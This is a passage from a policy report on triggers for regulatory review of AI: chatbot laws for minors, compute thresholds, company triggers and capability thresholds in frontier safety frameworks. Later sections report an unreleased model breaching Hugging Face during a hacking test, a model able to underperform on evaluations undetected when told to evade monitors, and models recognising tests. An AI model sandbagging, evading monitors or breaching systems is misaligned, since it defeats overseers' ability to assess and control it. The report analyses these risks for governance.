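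California went further in September 2026, when Newsom signed a package of laws that includes limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

The US Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously advanced the GUARD Act on 30 April 2026, according to the law firm Covington (2026). The bill would ban AI companions for minors and require all chatbots to verify users' ages, according to Northwestern University's journalism school, Medill (2026). The CHATBOT Act would instead require "family accounts" through which parents control their children's use. Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026) describes that bill as an early test of whether such rules can survive free-speech challenges. In June, the House passed its own online safety package by 267 votes to 117, without the duty of care that senators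 wanted (Stanciuc, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*, 2026). A Senate committee has since advanced rival proposals. NPR reported in September that no federal law yet governed AI systems or their developers.

The GUARD Act and the CHATBOT Act would change the product directly, by a ban or by parental controls. That can protect children faster than review would, but only against dangers that legislators have thought of.

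### Do age checks solve the problem?

If every company checked ages, none could claim not to know that children were using its chatbot. But companies would have to check everyone, including adults who ask about an illness, a divorce or a debt. Checks can involve photographs of identity documents or scans of faces, and that data can leak. In October 2025 Discord, a chat service, said that a breach at a contractor might have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which Discord had collected partly to settle disputes about age.

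Age checks do intrude on users' privacy, although some of the critics who oppose them have a financial interest. A vice president of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, told Transformer that nobody can verify that a user is a minor without invading privacy. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, opposes age verification and blanket bans, and prefers parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. But the GUARD Act's critics also include privacy advocates and civil liberties groups, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill*.

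The need to check users' ages is mostly a drawback of bans and of rules that treat each child differently. To trigger a review, a company only needs to know that some of its users are children, which it can learn from an anonymous survey. Reviewers can then ask how the chatbot behaves towards a 13-year-old without finding out which users are 13. The British tests come close to this, although a company that fails them may still check ages as a safety measure.

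### Triggering review by design

A trigger could also be based on a system's features instead of its users. California's AB 1064, which Governor Newsom vetoed in October 2025, took this approach. According to a presentation by WaTech (2025), Washington state's technology agency, the bill defined a companion chatbot as one that simulates a lasting humanlike relationship by doing three things together: remembering earlier conversations to personalise later ones, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters.

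The industry objected that the definition was too broad. Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* quotes Adam Kovacevich, who heads the Chamber of Progress, as writing that hardly any AI tool would fall outside it. Newsday reports the industry's claim that the bill would have taken away tutoring tools. That claim is exaggerated, because a maths tutor that remembers a pupil's mistakes meets one element of the definition but misses another if it never asks unprompted how the pupil is feeling. The objection is stronger for general assistants, which often have memory and may well ask a user about a job interview mentioned the day before.

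A design trigger can apply early, because the developer knows which features it is building long before anyone uses the product. Outsiders can check for those features by using the product. Avoidance is also less worrying than usual, because a company that removes unprompted emotional questions to escape review makes its product a little less like a companion, which is part of the rule's purpose. But the company can then keep the other features and escape review of how the chatbot answers someone who is suicidal. A general assistant with no romantic role-play or emotional prompts could still give a dangerous answer to a teenager who confides in it.

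Each approach covers products the other misses. A government could require review of any chatbot that a significant number of children are likely to use, judged by the British test, and also of any chatbot built to sustain a relationship, even if all its users are adults. General assistants would nearly always qualify, but reviewers wouldn't have to repeat all the work for each product, because a few large models power many of them. They could test a model's replies to people in crisis once per major version and look separately at what each company adds, such as a character, a voice or a memory. A tutoring firm that adds nothing risky would then have a short review. If small firms had to repeat the full review, the cost might push them out and leave children with the big general chatbots.

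A rule that requires review when a model reaches children or people in crisis would not cover a model with no public users. For example, a developer could give its engineers a system that can break into computer networks without triggering review under this rule.

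## What does a training-compute threshold catch, and what does it miss?

Under a training-compute threshold, a model goes to review when the number of arithmetic operations used to train it passes a set total, regardless of who uses it or for what. The rule catches the largest general-purpose models early and with little effort, even if they have no public users, because training them takes thousands of specialised chips and months of planning. It misses small models with dangerous skills, and it becomes less accurate every year unless regulators update it.

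### Why regulators count arithmetic

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers. Developers count the arithmetic this takes in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Lawmakers write the totals as powers of ten, so 10^25 FLOP is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 is ten times as much.

*Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, gives four reasons for basing a threshold on training compute. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Developers can estimate the figure before training and know it before release. Outsiders, such as the cloud companies that rent out the chips, could check it without seeing the developer's secrets. And compute is expensive, so a high threshold mainly affects companies that can afford to comply.

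Training compute is an indirect measure of danger. More compute usually makes a model more capable in general, and a more capable model can usually do more harm, but there are exceptions to both.

### A worked estimate

For a dense transformer, the standard design for language models in which every parameter helps to process every piece of text, a simple formula gives the approximate training compute:

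C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training compute can be estimated as C ≈ 6PD, where C is the compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (short chunks of text) the model processes in training. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token. Running the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

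Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, this takes an estimated 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25. The developer then adds reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is trained to repeat the behaviour that scored well. If this takes another 2 × 10^24 FLOP, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

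A developer can also estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they achieve. With the values for Nvidia's H100 chip in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), 10,000 chips running at half their top speed would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 23 days.

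The Commission accepts either method if the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30%. If a developer honestly estimates 9 × 10^24, the true figure could therefore be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25, so a developer near the threshold has some room to choose which side it is on.

### What the EU counts

The EU's threshold applies to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Commission presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and its provider must test it, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Models that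 were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Providers assess their own models and do not need permission to release them.

The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that adds to the model's abilities, with some exceptions.

| Counts towards the total | Does not count |
|---|---|
| The main training run and the developer's later training of the same model | Tests and safety evaluations |
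| Generating private synthetic data (training material written by a model), including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that anyone can get |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one | Training a larger model that then teaches this one |
| | Research that only taught the developer's staff something |

Industry lobbyists have objected to counting the compute used to generate synthetic data, saying that developers cannot trace how much went into the part of a dataset that ends up in training. The exception for public data also leaves a gap, because a company could generate a dataset, publish it and then train on it without counting the compute used to make it.

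The timing is good because developers have to estimate their compute before the main training run and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. In the example, a developer that had planned the reinforcement learning from the start would have to notify the Commission around the time the main run began. If it decided on the reinforcement learning later, the two weeks would start then. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Commission has also opened a channel for whistleblowers. This may be its best chance of hearing about a run that a company hides.

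### Contesting the presumption

When a developer notifies the Commission, it can argue that its model poses no systemic risk because it is less capable than the most advanced models. The developer must supply the evidence, which can include test results or forecasts, and meet all the duties while the Commission decides. The Commission does not accept the argument that safeguards make a highly capable model harmless.

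What counts as "most advanced" changes over time, so the provider of a model that barely passes 10^25 FLOP has a better case for exemption now than it would have had in 2023, when only a handful of models had used that much compute. The Commission can therefore exempt models one at a time as the threshold becomes outdated, though each exemption requires an application and a decision. It can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists.

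### When a company modifies someone else's model

A company that modifies another developer's model takes on the provider's duties only if its own training uses more than a third of the original model's compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. The European Commission expects training on that scale to change a model's risks significantly, and acknowledges that few companies currently do this much.

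The same training can therefore have different legal results depending on who does it. In the example, the developer's reinforcement learning took the model over the EU threshold. If a customer had done that training instead, the customer would have used 22% of the original compute, too little to become a provider. Probably neither company would have had to notify the Commission, even though the finished model would be identical.

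The one-third rule also doesn't depend on the purpose of the training. Teaching a model to stop refusing dangerous requests can take a tiny fraction of the compute used to build it.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set their thresholds at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's. The model in the example would be covered in Europe but not in either state. California counts compute from the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. Both states place heavier duties on large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315.

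| Law | Takes effect | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

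New York has opened registration, and fines there reach $1 million for a first violation, according to the trade publication The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois is the first state to require audits of these developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits are also the only duty in the table that requires regular outside examination of a company's work. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for a federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that state laws requiring published frameworks do not guarantee that the frameworks are any good.

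The revenue threshold protects small companies from heavy costs, but it can also exempt companies with plenty of money. A start-up with $3 billion from investors and no product yet could train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. In California it would have to report serious incidents, but it would not have to publish a safety framework until its revenue passed $500 million.

### Should the trigger be the company?

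Some people would drop the threshold for individual models and regulate the company instead. Any company that spent more than a set amount on AI research, or earned more than a set revenue, would have to submit its risky AI work to review. The review would cover small models, internal tools and experiments that no compute threshold would catch.

Auditors can check a company's spending in its accounts, and managers usually know months ahead whether they will pass a limit. A spending limit is also harder to avoid, because training two medium-sized models instead of one large one costs about the same in total. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend regulating organisations as one addition to rules about individual models, because models now gain much of their capability after training.

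A company trigger would miss small organisations, such as a ten-person team that adapts a public model to design toxins but spends and earns too little to be noticed. It could also cover too much, because a large company has thousands of harmless AI projects, and reviewers would still need a second rule to decide which ones deserve review.

ARI's plan combines the two approaches, covering a company only if it has trained or begun training a model at 10^26 FLOP and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Large AI companies pass the spending test easily. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Our latest work* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development. If Anthropic spent at that rate for a year and only 1% of the money went on training, it would still spend about four times ARI's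 minimum.

ARI's trigger applies only to companies that meet both conditions, so it misses everything that either condition would miss alone. ARI accepts this because it wants to cover only a handful of rich developers, where it thinks the most serious risks are concentrated. A rule that applied to companies meeting either condition would cover more companies and would be better suited to a light duty such as registration.

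### How many models pass each line?

In mid-2025, Epoch AI counted 33 publicly disclosed models above 10^25 FLOP, including two above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Forecasts that year predicted rapid growth in the number of such models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projected how much compute companies would use for training and how they would divide it between large and small models, and gave 90% ranges for its forecasts.

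| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected similar numbers for the higher threshold, with about 10 models above it by the start of 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

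Forecasts of how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP have been fairly accurate. By mid-2025, Epoch AI's count had passed the low end of Kumar and Manning's range for that year. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (April 2026) wrote that tens of models would probably cross the EU threshold in the coming months, and Kumar and Manning's median implies that 32 more will cross it during 2026.

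The forecasts for 10^26 are harder to judge and may have been too high. They assumed that the largest training runs would keep growing quickly. But after OpenAI's GPT-4.5 disappointed many people in February 2025, companies seemed less keen on ever-larger pretraining, the main run in which a model learns from huge amounts of text (Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*). Epoch AI put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, below the American threshold. Reinforcement learning also counts towards the total and may have put other models above the threshold.

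Outsiders cannot settle which models cross a compute threshold because many companies keep their compute secret. Epoch AI rated only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision and gave no number for eight models. It listed another 22 that might exceed the threshold. When a company had disclosed too little, Epoch AI often inferred compute from the model's test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch AI checked it. Relying on test scores defeats the purpose of counting compute, which is to predict ability before anyone can test it. Regulators are in a better position because they can demand the figures.

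### Should the line move?

A fixed threshold covers more models each year, including many that are no longer near the frontier. Kumar and Manning also tested a relative threshold, which covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest model so far. Their median forecast is that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. *Training Compute Thresholds* likewise recommends targeting the 10 to 20 most advanced models. In Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, the largest model had used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so the relative threshold would have been 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Only six of the 25 models with a numerical estimate reached it.

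A threshold set relative to the largest training run keeps the regulator's workload steady, but developers would find it harder to plan around because it would rise whenever a competitor finished a bigger run. It would also release models from scrutiny as the frontier advanced, even though a model that can help someone build a bioweapon does not become safer when a rival trains a larger one.

European governments have mostly argued for a higher threshold. Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) reports that France and Germany wanted to ease the burden on local companies, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. It made a review one of its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act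 secondary legislation* (2026), but in April it had still not committed to a change.

### Four ways to get more ability from less training

Researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train models. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, which is close to past estimates for language models. An ability that first took 10^26 FLOP would take about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years and 3.7 × 10^24 after three, well below the EU threshold. As AI progresses, a fixed threshold therefore starts to catch ordinary models and miss dangerous ones. Raising it would exempt more ordinary models but also more dangerous ones.

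Distillation can also keep a capable model under a compute threshold. A developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, and the small model picks up much of the large one's skill. The EU counts the compute used to generate the answers if they stay private, but not the compute used to train the large model. A distilled model can therefore fall below 10^25 FLOP even when the large model is far above it. New York's legislature tried to close this gap in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

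A training-compute threshold also misses the compute that developers and users add when a model runs, by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. Goemans and colleagues call the resulting improvement "inference gain", and report that a method for combining many attempts enabled a model with only 4 billion parameters to match o3-mini, a much stronger OpenAI reasoning model. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose weights anyone can download, beat Google's generally superior Gemini 3 on several tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times more tokens. This extra computing is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

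Finally, people can build tools around a model. Google's Big Sleep connects a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and was the first such agent to find a software flaw unknown to the software's makers. Groups with fewer resources have built similar systems. In autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built elaborate software around Anthropic's Claude Code to carry out cyberattacks. Once someone publishes the design of such a system, others can copy it for almost nothing, whereas a large training run stays expensive.

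Goemans and colleagues mostly work at Google DeepMind, which existing rules for model developers already cover, but their examples support the argument. They want to keep those rules and add others. Training still matters in their view, because a model with little training tends to gain less from elaborate tools, which work best with strong models.

### Small biology models

Compute thresholds are weakest for specialised models. ESM3, the protein model whose developers left out viral data, used about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold and a hundredth of the American one. Epoch AI searched for biology models above 10^25 FLOP and found none. The EU's rules would probably not cover such a model at any size, because it does only one kind of task and so isn't general-purpose.

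A model trained on the right data about viruses could be more dangerous than a chatbot trained with a hundred times the compute. A 2023 US executive order set a separate threshold for biology, requiring companies to report models trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10^23 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A lower threshold for biology covers more of the risk, but it also catches models that predict crop diseases, and as training becomes more efficient, dangerous models will eventually fall below it too. For biological models, the contents of the training data are a better guide to danger than compute.

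### Compute as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds accept most of these criticisms. Kumar and Manning cite Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who argue that compute should serve only as an initial filter to identify models that might be risky, which regulators can then examine more closely. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) see no technical obstacle to defining compute thresholds, but think that thresholds based on measured ability still need significant work.

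Using a compute threshold as an initial filter is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds cover too many models, as long as crossing it triggers only a notification and some tests. It doesn't answer the complaint that thresholds miss dangerous models, because nobody looks closely at models below the threshold.

The EU could keep 10^25 FLOP as the threshold at which developers must notify the Commission and share basic test results, and reserve the expensive duties for models that are near the frontier or whose test results indicate danger. This would give smaller European companies much of the relief that France and Germany wanted, and the Commission would still know which models exist. The Commission would also need a separate trigger for specialised biology models and would have to watch for modified versions of models that were harmless when first reported.

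## Can measured capabilities trigger review in time?

Under a capability threshold, a model's measured skills trigger review. Testers try to find out whether the model can do something dangerous, such as guide a novice through making a weapon. If it can, the developer must take the steps it set out beforehand. This can catch a small model with a rare skill that a compute threshold would miss. But by the time there is a model to test, its developer has already taken some of the risks that review should prevent.

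### An if-then rule

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the rule as two linked thresholds. If a measure of danger reaches one level, a measure of protection has to reach another, and a developer that can't provide the protection should stop developing or releasing the model until it can. For example, a company might decide that any model able to help novices grow a dangerous virus needs safeguards that expert attackers can't break in 100 hours. If such a model's safeguards fail after 20 hours, the company has to hold the model back.

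Much depends on how the rules treat inconclusive tests. If developers must add safeguards only after tests prove a danger, they benefit from testing badly, because weak tests are unlikely to prove it. Requiring safeguards unless tests rule the danger out reverses that incentive, because developers with weak tests would have to pay for the safeguards.

### The companies' thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in its version of 8 July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and one for automated research.

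| Threshold | What the AI can do | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help someone with, say, a science degree to make or obtain a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage, and to use it | Filter dangerous requests, vet users who need exemptions, keep trying to break its own safeguards, guard against theft |
| New chemical or biological weapons | Replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19 | Extend those protections to more uses, advise policymakers on early detection |
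| Automated AI research | Replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Log all critical development work and search the logs with AI, run ambitious security projects, publish findings for outside review |

Another threshold covers systems that people rely on heavily and that could carry out sabotage, such as by tampering with the training of their successors. The policy lists no threshold for hacking, although Claude Mythos Preview had advanced hacking skills.

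Anthropic's experts write a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the report is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the trust must approve the report only if Anthropic's case depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models. At least 200 employees see the full text. An outside reviewer must examine the report if it covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information, or if the trust asks for a review. Outside reviewers can publish criticism but can't block development or release.

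Crossing a threshold used to have a more definite consequence. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. The February 2026 rewrite separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers pause while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, for example if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and no strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The reasoning is coherent, but whether a dangerous test result stops the work now depends partly on what competitors do.

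OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement, and has a High threshold with a Critical one above it. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical for hacking if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. Axios reports in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI is rewriting the framework.

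Google DeepMind's thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, cover misuse, AI research and misalignment (a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend). According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), DeepMind also sets lower alert thresholds. If a model stays below the alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that models it develops before the next round of tests will stay below the critical one. This assumption holds only if no model improves by more than the gap between the two thresholds before those tests.

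### Astra, from test result to release

GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated Critical for hacking, and readers can follow the decision almost day by day in the company's public posts.

| Date in 2026 | Decision |
|---|---|
| 6 August | From early tests and expert judgement, OpenAI concludes that it cannot rule out Critical ability |
| 7 August | It announces this, pauses internal work on Astra that doesn't meet stricter security rules, and starts monitoring all use of Astra with tools |
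| 18 August | It discloses a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models and says its largest planned run is still on hold |
| 28 August | It restarts a large training run that it had paused |
| 1 September | It concludes that Astra is Critical and that its safeguards are good enough for release |
| 3 September | It releases Astra |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Experts then tested it on a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into attacks, one of which escaped the browser and ran commands on the computer running it.

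OpenAI also tested Astra's safeguards by trying to trick it into helping with prohibited hacking. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Separate filters are meant to catch what the model does not refuse. At launch, OpenAI limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers.

OpenAI acted on suspicion, 25 days before it reached a firm conclusion, which is how the cautious version of the rule should work. But the threshold was not solely responsible for OpenAI's response. The two-week pause followed a separate incident in which another unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also wrote the definition, ran the tests, judged the safeguards and decided to release the model. It promised to let government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra, but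 none of them could block the release.

### Testing before it is too late

The Hugging Face breach shows that a capability test can itself cause harm. The agents that broke in were taking a hacking test whose results were supposed to trigger safeguards, so a review that began when the results came in would have been too late.

One way to trigger review in time is to test partly trained copies of a model at checkpoints and leave a margin. Anthropic's early policy called for a sixfold buffer in "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If tests show that a model would need at least six times as much effective compute to gain a dangerous ability, and the next test comes after a fourfold increase, that test will happen before the model gains the ability. But the estimate of how much more compute the model needs may be wrong. Anthropic (2026), in the policy's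 published history, admits that one set of its evaluations was not designed to establish the buffer and that its techniques did not allow it to predict the buffer with confidence. The company dropped the fixed number in 2024.

Developers can also monitor training itself. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which automated detectors monitor all reinforcement learning and testing that gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After the most serious alarms, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. It can interrupt a break-in, but it won't reveal a dangerous skill that the model hasn't used.

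#### Forecasts from training

Developers can forecast a model's capabilities before they can test it for dangerous skills. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning teaches the model to write code or solve scientific problems. Kaplan (2026) says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on loss and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

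In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models and found that pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous few years. A test schedule based on the old trend would have left far too long between tests.

Loss is a poor limit on its own, however. Pachocki himself lists four difficulties: companies' figures are hard to compare, loss is a weak measure of specific dangers, it doesn't capture progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) adds that companies could game a loss limit, though less easily than a written argument that a model is safe, and recommends using it as one part of a wider system. Loss could still help trigger review, since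 an unexpected drop would be a good reason to run the next tests sooner.

#### A threshold met by expectation

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on 10 November Anthropic told US securities regulators that it had met its automated-research threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

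Anthropic's threshold can depend on the pace of progress as well as on one model. Anthropic defines a doubled pace as one year's progress equalling two years' progress at the normal rate. Suppose developers normally triple their compute each year and improve their algorithms enough to triple what they get from it. The gain is then 3 × 3 = 9-fold in one year and 9 × 9 = 81-fold in two, so the pace has doubled if a single year brings an 81-fold gain. The threshold also requires that automation plausibly caused a substantial part of the increase and that the trend looks likely to accelerate further.

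Such a threshold is extremely hard to apply when the measured value is close to it. Anthropic's August report put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw the unredacted version and calculated that the company's figures implied 1.97. In the example above, a factor of 1.97 gives a gain of about 76-fold and a factor of two gives 81-fold, and nobody can measure progress that finely. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

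Allowing forecasts avoids waiting for late evidence, but it makes the decision harder to check. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from disclosing forecasts for future models, so the public can see the conclusion but not much of the evidence. Anthropic also said it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold. An if-then rule is supposed to settle those implications beforehand, and the policy does list plans for this case.

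#### Review before internal use

Developers can also hold a new model back from their own staff until it passes a check. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra-class models now go through an alignment evaluation that can block internal use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also describes a review before internal deployment. The companies run these checks themselves, and the public may learn of a problem much later. Anthropic's policy gives it 30 days to publish an analysis after it decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed, and staff may already be using the model by then.

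Amodei wants legislation to require a risk assessment each time a company starts to train a new frontier model or use one internally. He also proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimate how much such waits would slow AI development. Their estimates broadly agree, but both use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation.

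| Milestone | Delay from a 60-to-90-day wait | Delay from a 14-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | About 2 months | About 2 weeks |
| Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | 3.5 to 5 months | About 4 weeks |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 126 days, for a 60-day wait | 37 days |

The delays are modest because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker. Postponing a training run has even less effect if other research continues. Anthropic postponed its next model by six weeks, to January, and moved more than 100 staff to safety work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Lifland's model put the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities at two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate.

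To be useful for review, though, a trigger has to leave reviewers enough time to finish. OpenAI took 25 days to move from suspicion to a conclusion about Astra. Anthropic asks outside reviewers of its Risk Reports to comment within 30 days. The six people who examined DeepMind's safety case each spent about one day a week on it for three months. None of these would fit into 14 days, but a full-time team could do any of them in 60 to 90 days.

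The 60-to-90-day wait would still need its own trigger, because it applies only to models with "significantly greater" capabilities. A company could improve its models in small steps and treat none of them as significant. Lifland's estimates assume that the wait covers every small improvement, so a looser rule would achieve less.

### When the tests are wrong

Testers have to draw out a model's best performance, which researchers call elicitation. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low. If a model solves a task 20% of the time, at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed about 89% of the time. An attacker who can recognise a working answer could use all ten, so a test that allows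 only one attempt can badly understate the danger.

A model might also deliberately underperform in evaluations. OpenAI found that Astra could do this without detection when testers pushed it to evade its monitors. The testers had told the model to do this, and in other tests Astra broke security rules less often than its predecessor, so the result shows that Astra can underperform, not that it tends to. It still weakens any safety argument that depends on a low score. Anthropic's latest Risk Report lists a related limitation, that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

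Saturated tests cause a different error. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so the test could not measure the limit of its skill, and OpenAI also worried that the model had seen some of the material in training. OpenAI built a replacement from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws.

Weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance cause a capability threshold to miss models that should be reviewed. When models saturate the available tests, a cautious threshold also triggers review of models that don't need it, because the developer has no test hard enough to rule the capability out. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it was becoming harder to rule out its automated-research threshold with confidence and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Harder tests would help,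 but they would have to be built faster than models improve.

### How outsiders rate the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the research group SaferAI, scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave supporting quotations, reasons and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. They also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best commitment that any of the 12 had made on each criterion.

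| Area | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Low scores are unsurprising when companies are compared with industries that have decades of experience. The 54% is harder to excuse, because at least one company had already made each of those commitments. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without defining them in measurable terms. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. These weaknesses matter for a trigger because outsiders cannot tell whether a company has crossed a threshold it has not clearly defined. Under SB 53, California can fine companies for breaking their own frameworks, which may give them another reason to keep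 the wording vague.

The scores measure companies' written commitments rather than their conduct, and they depend more on whether a commitment exists than on how good it is. They also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy, so the 34% score doesn't apply to the current version.

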